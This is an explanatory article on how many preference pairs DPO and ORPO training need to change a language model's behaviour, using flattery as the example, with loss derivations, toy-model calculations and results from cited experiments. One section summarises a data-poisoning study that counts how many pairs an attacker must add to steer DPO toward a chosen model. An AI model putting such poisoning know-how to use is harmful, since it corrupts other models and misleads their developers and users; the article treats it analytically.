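# How many preference pairs it takes to change a language model's behaviour

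## Preference pairs, DPO, ORPO and how a behaviour change is measured

Preference training methods adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. A developer collects prompts with two answers each, marks the better answer in each pair, and trains the model on these comparisons. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models trained with DPO or with a mixture that includes it.

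General-purpose preference datasets are large: the dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues. Many practical projects are much smaller and aim at one habit. Suppose someone has 200 pairs that discourage flattery. Will training on them change the model, and how would that person know? One of the pairs might read:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Here is the first line of my novel: "It was a rainy day and the rain was very wet." I'm sending it to agents tomorrow. What do you think? |
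| Chosen answer | I would hold off for a day. "The rain was very wet" repeats what "rainy" has already told the reader, and nobody is in the scene yet. Try opening with what your main character is doing in the rain. |
| Rejected answer | What a wonderful opening! It sets the mood at once and your voice is so confident. Any agent would be lucky to read this. Send it! |

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. The two answers above differ in flattery, but also in length, in exclamation marks and in whether they offer advice. Nothing in the training signal marks which difference the developer had in mind. A model could therefore learn many different things from one pair, and a varied set of pairs narrows the possibilities only if flattery is the one difference that recurs throughout.

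### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest use of the 200 pairs is to discard the rejected answers and train the model to imitate the chosen ones. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and SFT raises the probabilities of the tokens in the given answer by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

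Here x is the prompt, y the answer to imitate, |y| its length in tokens, y_t its t-th token and y_{<t} the tokens before it. The symbol π_θ stands for the model's probabilities, and θ for the weights that training adjusts.

This loss has no term that lowers the probability of a flattering answer. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers of a public dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and a tone, and training on one makes all of these more likely. SFT on 200 candid replies may reduce flattery, or it may mostly teach the model the topic, format and tone of writing advice.

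### The DPO loss

DPO uses both answers. Its derivation starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback: find the model that earns the highest average reward r(x,y), minus a penalty of β times its divergence from a frozen starting copy, the reference model π_ref. That problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this expression for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula under which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss needs no separate reward model:

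$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m)\big], \qquad m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected answer y_l (for "winning" and "losing"). Δ_θ is log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the trained model, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. Each log-probability is for a whole answer, so it is a sum over tokens. The margin m, which β multiplies, is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference model does. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^{−z}) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the training pairs.

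Before the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, weighting each pair by σ(−β × margin). This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model has already learned contribute less.

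The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. The weight falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 20 when β is 0.1, and at a margin of 4 when β is 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, with a risk of over-optimisation, as Lambert notes.

### The ORPO loss

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, has no reference model. Hong and colleagues took the SFT loss on the chosen answer and added a contrast between the two answers:

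$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

P_θ(y|x) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, so an answer doesn't look improbable just because it is long. The odds are the chance of producing the answer, on this per-token scale, divided by the chance of not producing it. The training loss is the average of this expression over all pairs.

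The constant λ weights the contrast against the imitation. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. λ serves a different purpose from DPO's β, although some software gives both the same name, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out. A "beta" of 0.1 can therefore set unrelated things in DPO and ORPO scripts.

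With λ at zero, ORPO is plain SFT on the chosen answers. The imitation term still applies at any other value, so 200 candid replies could reduce flattery in an ORPO run even if the rejected answers contributed nothing. Testing whether the comparisons contributed to a drop in flattery therefore requires a control run of SFT on the same chosen answers for the same number of steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report figures that allow a rough version of this comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. After correction for answer length, the SFT model won 6.7% of comparisons and the ORPO model 14.8%. The contrast probably accounts for much of that gap, but extra training may explain part of it. ORPO did best with two passes over the data and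 a λ of 1, whereas the SFT model they describe had one pass.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with an imitation-only baseline, SFT on the chosen responses. In summarising Reddit posts, this baseline did not improve significantly on the starting model. An AI judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

Two related methods, SimPO and KTO, appear often in the same literature. Like ORPO, SimPO uses no reference model. It trains the model to make the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

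### Dose, passes, steps and learning rate

The dose is the number of distinct preference pairs used in training. A pass (or epoch) is one use of every pair. A step is one update of the model's weights, computed from a small batch of pairs. The learning rate scales the size of each update.

With ten pairs to a batch, training on 100 pairs ten times and on 1,000 pairs once both take 100 steps, although the doses differ by a factor of ten. In the 100-pair run, the model trains on the same prompts repeatedly and can lower its loss by memorising their wording, whereas every update in the 1,000-pair run uses new pairs. Readers therefore need both the dose and the number of steps to know how much data the developer used and how heavily the model was trained on it.

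Training settings can vary widely while the preference data stay fixed. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tried 4,000 and 20,000 steps, three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and values of β from 0.1 to 1 in its experiments on fixed preference datasets. The learning rate alone can determine whether a given number of pairs has a visible effect, so a claim that 200 pairs suffice is incomplete unless it includes the learning rate.

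The number of distinct pairs also doesn't measure how varied they are. A set of 200 pairs about 200 different situations is the same size as a set of 200 pairs that reword 20 situations, but the second gives a model much less to learn from.

### Margins and behaviour rates

Three measurements can each serve as evidence that training worked.

- The margin on training pairs is almost free, because the software computes it at every step (for ORPO, which has no reference model, one can compute it afterwards against a saved copy of the starting model).
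- The margin on held-out pairs uses pairs of the same kind that the developer kept out of training. If it grows, the model has picked up something beyond the wording of particular answers.
- The behaviour rate is the share of test prompts on which the model, writing freely, shows the behaviour: here, the share of replies that flatter.

The person with 200 pairs wants to change the behaviour rate. The effect of training is the trained model's behaviour rate minus that of a stated comparison model, which may be the starting model or an SFT control.

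Margins can rise a long way while the behaviour rate stays flat, and one reason is that the starting model may strongly favour the rejected reply. Suppose it gives the flattering reply about the novel a log-probability of −40 and the candid reply −60, and training moves them to −45 and −57. The margin is now 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, but the flattering reply is still about 160,000 times as probable as the candid one. The candid reply becomes more probable only when the margin passes 20, which brings the loss below 0.13.

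Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved the general form of this result in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and checked how often it matters. They trained three models with DPO on a public dialogue dataset, using three seeds for each. They show one run in detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly, although the margins had grown throughout. These results come from one general dataset, and pairs about a single, consistent behaviour may be easier to reorder.

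Even a reversed order would not show that the model's behaviour had changed. A pair compares two exact strings, the model will almost never write either of them word for word, and there are many other ways to flatter a novelist. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the chosen answer's log-probability drifts down. The probability taken from both answers goes to other text, and the DPO loss does not determine whether that text is candid.

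Training also differs from use because the model is trained on sentences that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it tends to begin with a compliment, the rest of its answer depends on how it continues from a compliment, which the chosen answers never show. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general weakness of training on fixed pairs, since a model can get better at ranking curated answers and still make errors that arise only in its own text.

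Experiments support this, at least for general answer quality. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* describes a test that trained a weaker model on pairs in which a strong model had written both answers. The weaker model improved only slightly on its SFT starting point, and its win rate stayed low. Chen and colleagues compared how often their Pythia model ranked pairs correctly with how often a judge preferred the answers it generated. Both rose early in training. As the weights moved further from the starting point, ranking kept improving but the generated answers got worse.

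Margins are useful as an early signal, but they are a poor substitute for the behaviour rate. A held-out margin that has not moved at all is a good reason to check the training setup.

Measuring how often a model flatters is difficult because a person or another model has to decide what counts as flattery. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from their DPO model with those of a rival method, using two versions of the judging instructions. On the same summaries, the DPO model won 47% of the time under one version and 54% under the other, while human raters preferred it 58% of the time. Rewording the judging prompt could likewise change a measured flattery rate by seven points, so the judge, its instructions and the sampling settings have to stay the same for every model compared.

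### Detectable, large and general changes

Suppose the starting model flatters on 60% of test prompts. With enough test prompts and training runs, a fall to 57% may be detectable but still too small for any user to notice, while a fall to 20% is large. The size of fall that counts as success depends on the purpose, and the developer should set it before looking at the results. The threshold dose is the smallest dose whose effect reliably exceeds that size, so the same model will have different thresholds for a 3-point fall and a 30-point fall. The dose need not rise in proportion to the required fall, since the behaviour rate may follow an S-shaped curve as the dose grows.

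A large change in behaviour can also be narrow. If all 200 prompts concern fiction, the model may become candid about novels but go on praising bad business plans. New prompts about fiction test whether it has merely memorised the training set, but prompts from other areas are needed to test whether it flatters less in general. Rafailov and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving news articles to a model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. Its win rate against human-written summaries was 36%, compared with about 61% on Reddit, though the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two sets of human summaries may differ in quality. A test set for flattery should also include good work, because a model that had learned to criticise everything would also have a low flattery rate.

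### Seeds and confidence intervals

Training is partly random because the software shuffles the pairs and often starts an adapter, a small set of added weights, from random values. A number called the training seed determines these random choices. Two runs with the same pairs and settings but different seeds produce different models, whose behaviour rates can differ.

A confidence interval is a range around a measured value that shows how far chance could have moved it. If the whole study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. An interval accounts only for variation in what the study repeated. Suppose a single training run reduces flattery to 48% on 200 test prompts. An interval calculated from those prompts runs from roughly 41% to 55%, which excludes the original 60%. But it describes only that one trained model, and accounts only for chance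 in which prompts were in the test. A second run on the same 200 pairs might come out at 58%. Measuring that variation takes several runs with different seeds and an interval that treats each run as one observation.

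## What the loss functions predict about the number of pairs

The DPO and ORPO losses determine how strongly each preference pair affects the model at each training step. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can use them to calculate how the rate of a behaviour should rise during training. The exact number of pairs predicted depends on those assumptions, but the shape of the curve is less sensitive to them.

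### The push from one DPO pair

For a single pair with margin m, the DPO loss is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the loss changes with the margin at a rate of −βσ(−βm). The reference model is frozen, so the margin depends on the weights only through the trained model's two log-probabilities. The gradient for one pair is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

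The bracket sets the direction of the push, and its strength is βσ(−βm), the pair's weight times β. With β at 0.1, the strength starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 at a margin of 20. If training on other pairs has moved the model against this pair's label, to a margin of −20, the strength rises to 0.088, close to its maximum of 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight, in which every push has the same strength throughout training, can make the model degenerate.

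β therefore scales the size of each update as well as setting how quickly the weight fades. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) sets out to separate these two roles, which a single setting controls in ordinary DPO.

The margin measures how far the model has moved on a pair since the start of training. A pair that the starting model ranks incorrectly therefore gets the same initial weight as one it ranks correctly, and a rare behaviour gets no extra weight for being rare.

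### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model can answer any request for feedback in only two ways, candidly or with flattery, and is candid on a share p of all prompts. Its only parameter is the log-odds of candour, s = log(p/(1−p)). In every pair the chosen answer is candid and the rejected answer flatters, so the margin is simply s minus its starting value s₀. With one pair per step and a step size η, each update is

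$$s \leftarrow s + \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(s - s_0)\big)$$

If the model initially gives the candid answer 5% of the time, with β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the first pair adds 0.025 to the log-odds of that answer, and later pairs add slightly less.

| Pairs used | Gain in log-odds (the margin) | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 32 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 64 | 1.54 | 20% |
| 127 | 2.94 | 50% |
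| 255 | 5.47 | 93% |

The log-odds rise almost in a straight line, because σ(−βm) falls only from 0.50 to 0.37 over 255 pairs. The behaviour rate rises less evenly, with the first 32 pairs adding 5 percentage points and pairs 97 to 128 adding 17. This is because a small change in log-odds changes the rate by p(1−p) times as much, a factor of 0.05 when the rate is 5% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Someone who tested this model after 30 pairs and again after 130 might conclude that there is a threshold in between, even though each pair raised the log-odds by nearly the same amount.

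The starting rate matters for the same reason. Fifty pairs add 1.21 to the log-odds wherever the model starts, but the visible effect varies enormously:

| Starting rate | Rate after 50 pairs | Pairs needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 57 |
| 5% | 15% | 127 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 337 |

With 200 test prompts, the change from 0.1% to 0.3% would be too small to see, since the expected number of candid replies is below one both before and after training. A flat behaviour rate after training on few pairs is therefore weak evidence that the pairs had no effect. In this toy example, the change would show up in held-out margins, and also on test prompts where the starting model is already candid fairly often.

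None of these counts applies to a real model, because halving the step size doubles all of them. Common optimisers also rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels β's effect as a multiplier.

A more serious omission is that the toy model doesn't account for variety among pairs. Training once on each of 127 different pairs gives exactly the same curve as training 127 times on one pair, so the model predicts the effect of the number of training steps but not of the number of different pairs. It also assumes that every pair affects every prompt equally. In a real network, a pair about a novel changes the answer to a question about a business plan only to the extent that the two depend on the same weights. The toy model also has only two possible replies, so any probability lost by flattery must go to candour, whereas a real model can shift it to text that is neither.

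### Labels as noisy votes

Distinct pairs matter partly because each one adds separate information about what people prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers one answer to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose annotators prefer candour to flattery 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. The developer has to estimate this difference from the labels.

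| Labelled pairs | 95% interval around an observed 75% | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% to 85% | 23 points |
| 200 | 69% to 80% | 12 points |
| 800 | 72% to 78% | 6 points |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Fifty labels are enough to establish which style most annotators prefer when the split is 75 to 25, but a 55 to 45 split would take about 380. Both figures assume that the labels are independent, and labels on rewordings of a single comparison would not be.

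Disagreement also slows training. Each label that favours candour pushes the toy model towards it with strength βσ(−βm), and each opposing label pushes the model away with strength βσ(βm). If a share q of the labels favours candour, the average push is β(q − σ(βm)). At the start of training, this is 0.25β for a 75% majority and 0.5β for unanimous labels. With the 75% majority, the toy model needs about 280 pairs on average to reach a 50% behaviour rate, compared with 127 when the labels are unanimous.

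DPO stops increasing the margin m when σ(βm) equals q, the majority's share of the votes. With a 75% majority and β = 0.1, this happens at a margin of 11, which raises the toy model's candour from 5% to more than 99.9%. The vote share is therefore a poor guide to the final behaviour rate. DPO fits a reward difference to the votes and divides it by β, so when β is small, even a modest majority makes the model choose the preferred behaviour almost every time.

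Adding pairs does not reduce the error that comes from assuming a Bradley–Terry model when the annotators' preferences don't fit one. For example, annotators might prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of three rewards can reproduce that cycle. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a quantity that is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences. It divides DPO's error into three parts: the limits of the network, the departure from Bradley–Terry and the error from finite data. Only the error from finite data shrinks as the developer adds pairs.

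### Clean labels and the stopping time

A developer who writes pairs to instil one behaviour usually marks the same style as chosen every time, so q is 1. The average push β(1 − σ(βm)) then never reaches zero, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) derives this from the Bradley–Terry model: if one answer always wins, the implied reward difference is infinite, and the best model gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β. A larger β only slows the approach to that point.

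In the toy model, the behaviour rate passes 93% after 255 steps, 99% after about 376 and 99.9% after about 533. The rate doesn't level off at a value fixed by the 255 pairs, so the developer determines the size of the effect by choosing the number of passes and the learning rate.

Noisy labels may not prevent this in practice. The toy model has a finite optimum, at a margin of 11, because it has one parameter for all pairs, which has to fit conflicting votes. Real datasets often have a single label for each pair, and a large network can fit each label individually, including the mistaken ones. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* therefore predicts the problem in typical preference datasets, where a trained model may rarely produce anything like the good answers it trained on. This is one possible reason for the decline in some experiments after too many pairs.

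Hong and colleagues needed early stopping when they trained their DPO baselines. They planned three passes but kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, which usually came from the first or second pass because the loss rose in the third.

A variant called IPO replaces DPO's loss with one that keeps the margin from growing without limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO still controls only the relative probability of the two answers, so their individual probabilities can drift far from the reference model's.

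### How many pairs reach a chosen target

An explicit penalty on moving the weights does give the loss a finite optimum, so a definite number of pairs is needed to reach a given target model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to make DPO training produce a particular model. The same calculation applies to a well-meaning developer with a target model in mind.

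They added a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the DPO loss, where θ_ref holds the reference model's weights (this λ is unrelated to ORPO's). They also assumed a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Let D be the distance from the reference weights to the target. At the optimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pushes from the pairs. Measured along the line from the reference to the target, and with m_i as the margin of pair i, that balance is

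$$\lambda D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i}{1 + e^{x_i}}, \qquad x_i = \beta m_i$$

Each term is a scaled margin multiplied by its DPO weight. The product is small when the margin is small, and also when the margin is large, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. It peaks at about 0.28, when x = 1.28. No pair can contribute more than that, so reaching the target takes at least λD²/0.28 pairs, or roughly 3.6λD². The published bound also allows for a small error in reaching the target. Nika and colleagues showed that a matching number of pairs is enough when no other data is present.

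A target twice as far away thus takes four times as many pairs. If the dataset already contains other pairs, the number needed depends on whether they move the model toward the target or away from it. The lower bound falls by the number of existing pairs and may become uninformative, while the upper bound rises with that number.

These results count identical copies as separate pairs, and the optimal dataset consists entirely of such copies, so it contains only one distinct pair. Like the toy model, the formula measures accumulated push and doesn't require the pairs to differ. It also depends entirely on the penalty. Ordinary DPO has no penalty of this kind, and when λ is zero the minimum disappears. This agrees with the earlier finding that a few clean pairs can move a model any distance if training continues long enough.

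### How quickly more labels improve the result

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, asked how close DPO comes to the best possible model when it learns from n noisy labels. They measured success by the reward-minus-divergence objective from which DPO derives. The shortfall from the best attainable value satisfies

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

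and no method using the same kind of pairs can do better than a bound of the same form with a smaller constant. The matrix I records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each direction of the weights. Σ records how much the selected pairs differ along each direction, and Σ† is its inverse, restricted to directions that comparisons can identify. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the product. It is large when a direction matters for the model's output but the two answers in a pair seldom differ along it.

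Doubling the number of pairs halves this shortfall, which is consistent with the square-root law for votes. The error in the weights still shrinks with the square root of n, but the objective is flat at its peak, so a small error reduces the objective by an amount roughly proportional to the error squared.

Σ also reflects differences that always occur together. If every candid reply is also the shorter one in its pair, adding more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish a preference for candour from a preference for brevity.

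Han and colleagues used the formula to choose which pairs to label. In one test they generated two film-review continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and trained GPT-2-large with DPO on 175 of the pairs. Pairs sampled by their criterion gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and divergence from the reference model than the first 175 pairs in the pool. In a second test they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 80,400 or 96,480 dialogue pairs from a pool of 160,800, and pairs chosen by the criterion again gave better results than an arbitrary selection. These comparisons support choosing pairs this way, but they do not test the 1/n rate, which would require a known best model.

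In simulations where the best model was known, uniform random sampling improved with more labels but used them less efficiently than the criterion did. A rule that favoured the starting model's likely answers performed poorly and hardly improved with more labels. Comparing a model's most typical answers with one another can therefore waste labels, at least when those answers have similar rewards.

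*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for a related task, learning a reward function to within an error ε from pairs sampled at random. For N problems with K candidate answers each, and a reward with d dimensions, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as

$$N K^2 \log K + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the number of comparisons needed for random sampling to produce every possible pair at least once. Choosing comparisons carefully, and inferring that A beats C when A beats B and B beats C, reduces this to about K log K per problem. The second term follows the same square-root law as before, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Like the shortfall formula, this bound leaves its constants unspecified, so nobody can use it to work out whether 200 pairs are enough.

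### Where the assumptions fail for large networks

The upper bound of Han and colleagues applies only above a minimum number of pairs, which grows with the number of parameters. For a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, the bound gives no guarantee at 175 pairs unless its constants are tiny. Fine-tuning may succeed with so few pairs because it uses a small number of directions that earlier training has already shaped, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

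The proof also requires that some setting of the weights reproduces the ideal model exactly, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the pairs cover every identifiable direction and that the loss has a single best solution. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may hold only approximately for large networks. The requirement of a single best solution is especially doubtful, because a neural network can have many equally good solutions, and the one that training reaches may depend on the initial weights and the path of optimisation. Neither bound includes the resulting differences between training runs.

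Nika and colleagues assume that features are fixed and the loss is fully minimised, whereas training changes a network's internal features and typically stops early. They also assume that the attacker can find an answer with any desired difference in features, which a person writing pairs cannot do.

### What each step changes

Results about single steps avoid the need for complete minimisation. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed one gradient step and found that the log-probability of an answer changes roughly in proportion to a product of three quantities:

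- the gap between how often the answer wins its comparisons and how often the current model implies that it should win
- how often the answer appears in the data
- the square of its sensitivity to the weights

If a chosen answer appears in only one pair, its win rate is 1 and the model's implied win rate is σ(βm). The gap between them is σ(−βm), which is the DPO weight.

The theorem predicts that the probability of an answer that never appears in the data stays the same, because there is no gap to close. Kim and colleagues proved a related result for the finished model. If one model minimises the DPO loss, so does any other that keeps the same relative probabilities among the answers in the data, however it distributes the remaining probability. On this account, no number of flattery pairs would determine how a model replies to a new prompt.

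In the experiments, one step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and hardly changed unrelated answers, as the theorem predicts. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, which the theorem does not predict. The theorem assumes that each answer has its own parameter, while a language model uses the same weights for all of them. This spillover between similar answers allows a few hundred pairs to change behaviour on prompts outside the dataset.

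Similarity between answers can also work against the developer. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on many pairs together, a large number of chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to training against a rejected answer, which can also lower the probability of similar chosen answers in other pairs. The toy model adds up the effects of separate pairs, so it can overestimate the effect of training on more of them.

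### The ORPO gradient

Write P_w and P_l for the geometric mean token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. With ORPO's imitation and contrast terms combined, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_w}\right)\nabla_\theta \log P_w \;+\; \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-P_l}\,\nabla_\theta \log P_l, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}_w/\text{odds}_l}$$

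The 1 in the first bracket comes from imitation, and everything multiplied by λ comes from the contrast. Suppose both answers have a mean token probability of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the push toward the chosen answer has a strength of 1.08 and the push against the rejected answer has a strength of 0.08, a ratio of 13 to 1. With λ at 1, the strengths are 1.83 and 0.83.

The weight δ resembles DPO's σ(−βm), but it depends on how the model ranks the answers now, not on how it ranked them at the start. It also changes slowly, because it uses per-token averages. If the earlier replies about the novel, with starting log-probabilities of −40 and −60, each have 50 tokens, the flattering reply is almost 500 million times as probable as the other. Yet δ is only 0.65, compared with 0.5 if the two were equally likely.

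The factors 1/(1−P) grow as an answer becomes more probable, from 1.1 at a mean token probability of 0.1 to 10 at 0.9. (The text of the ORPO paper at one point describes them as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low, which is the reverse of what the formula gives.)

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen answers' log-probabilities rose alongside those of the rejected answers, which did not fall. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected answers less likely. At 1, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. The first two results fit the strengths above, but the strengths alone would not predict the third, which depends on how much the two answers' gradients overlap.

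ORPO can be compared directly with DPO in the toy model if each reply counts as a single token. ORPO's push on the log-odds is then (1−p) + 2λσ(−2s), which shrinks as candour becomes more common. The figures below start from 5% candour and use a smaller step size for ORPO, so that its first step matches DPO's. The SFT row uses ORPO's step size with λ set to zero.

| Method | Pairs to reach 50% | Pairs to reach 90% |
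|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 127 | 237 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 146 | 585 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 179 | 648 |

DPO and ORPO need similar numbers of pairs to reach 50%, but ORPO needs far more to reach 90%. DPO's weight has barely fallen by then, because a margin of 5 is small when β is 0.1, whereas ORPO's imitation term has little effect once the model is usually candid. At this value of λ, ORPO's contrastive term reduces the number of pairs needed by only 10% to 20% compared with SFT alone. Real answers have many tokens, so the sizes of these gaps are specific to the toy model.

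Hong and colleagues argue that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. They base this on its gradient and on a DPO baseline on Llama 2 whose outputs they could not evaluate. They trained on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback for up to ten passes, so their results don't show how ORPO behaves with a few hundred pairs.

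## Experiments that vary the size of a general preference dataset

The theory doesn't specify its constants, so only experiments can show how many pairs a real network needs. Most experiments that vary the number of pairs use general preference datasets, which mix chat, mathematics, code and safety, and measure the result with benchmarks of overall quality.

### The Olmo 3 sweep

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of choosing how much preference data to use. It covers the Allen Institute for AI's Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models, which answer directly. The institute released the models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, with their training data and intermediate checkpoints.

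In one study, most of the pairs had a chosen answer written by a 32-billion-parameter model and a rejected answer written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which guaranteed a strong contrast in quality. The researchers ran DPO on different numbers of these pairs and compared scores on several benchmarks. Scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs either brought no gain or lowered the score. Scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, were still rising when the other two began to fall.

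Ettinger and colleagues therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. They trained candidates with various combinations of the two and chose among them using benchmark scores and their own reading of sample answers. They settled on these doses:

| Model | Preference pairs | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | about 1,170 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
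| 32B Think | 200,000 | about 1,560 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | about 2,030 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every run made one pass over the data in batches of 128 pairs, so the number of updates is the number of pairs divided by 128. All three used a DPO loss that divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so their β of 5 is not comparable with the usual 0.1.

These dataset sizes were the best of those tried for models that have to do well at many tasks. They are not evidence that a smaller dataset would have failed. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked at far fewer pairs than the 260,000 used for the Instruct model. Its final dataset added other kinds of pairs, so the peaks may have moved, but a size that suits the benchmarks as a whole can still be too large for one of them.

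When training makes a single pass over the data, doubling the number of pairs also doubles the number of updates, so the decline after the peak could come from the extra updates. Ettinger and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe the sweep over learning rate and dataset size as a way to control the total amount of optimisation.

The number of preference pairs is only loosely related to how hard a run pushes the model's weights. A crude measure of that push is the peak learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. By this measure, the 7B Instruct run pushed the weights about 22 times as hard as the 7B Think run, with fewer than twice as many pairs.

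AIME scores may have peaked late because the models' answers kept getting longer after adding pairs had stopped improving anything else. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs write longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores increase with response length.

### A flat line between 5,000 and 20,000 pairs

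In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), Huang, Lin and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs over a lower range. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO to follow system prompts that impose several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required tone. They tested the trained models on SysBench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations.

| DPO pairs | Constraints satisfied | Instructions with every constraint satisfied |
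|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.89% | 55.87% |
| 5,000 | 80.56% | 66.67% |
| 15,000 | 80.91% | 67.60% |
| 20,000 | 80.25% | 66.80% |

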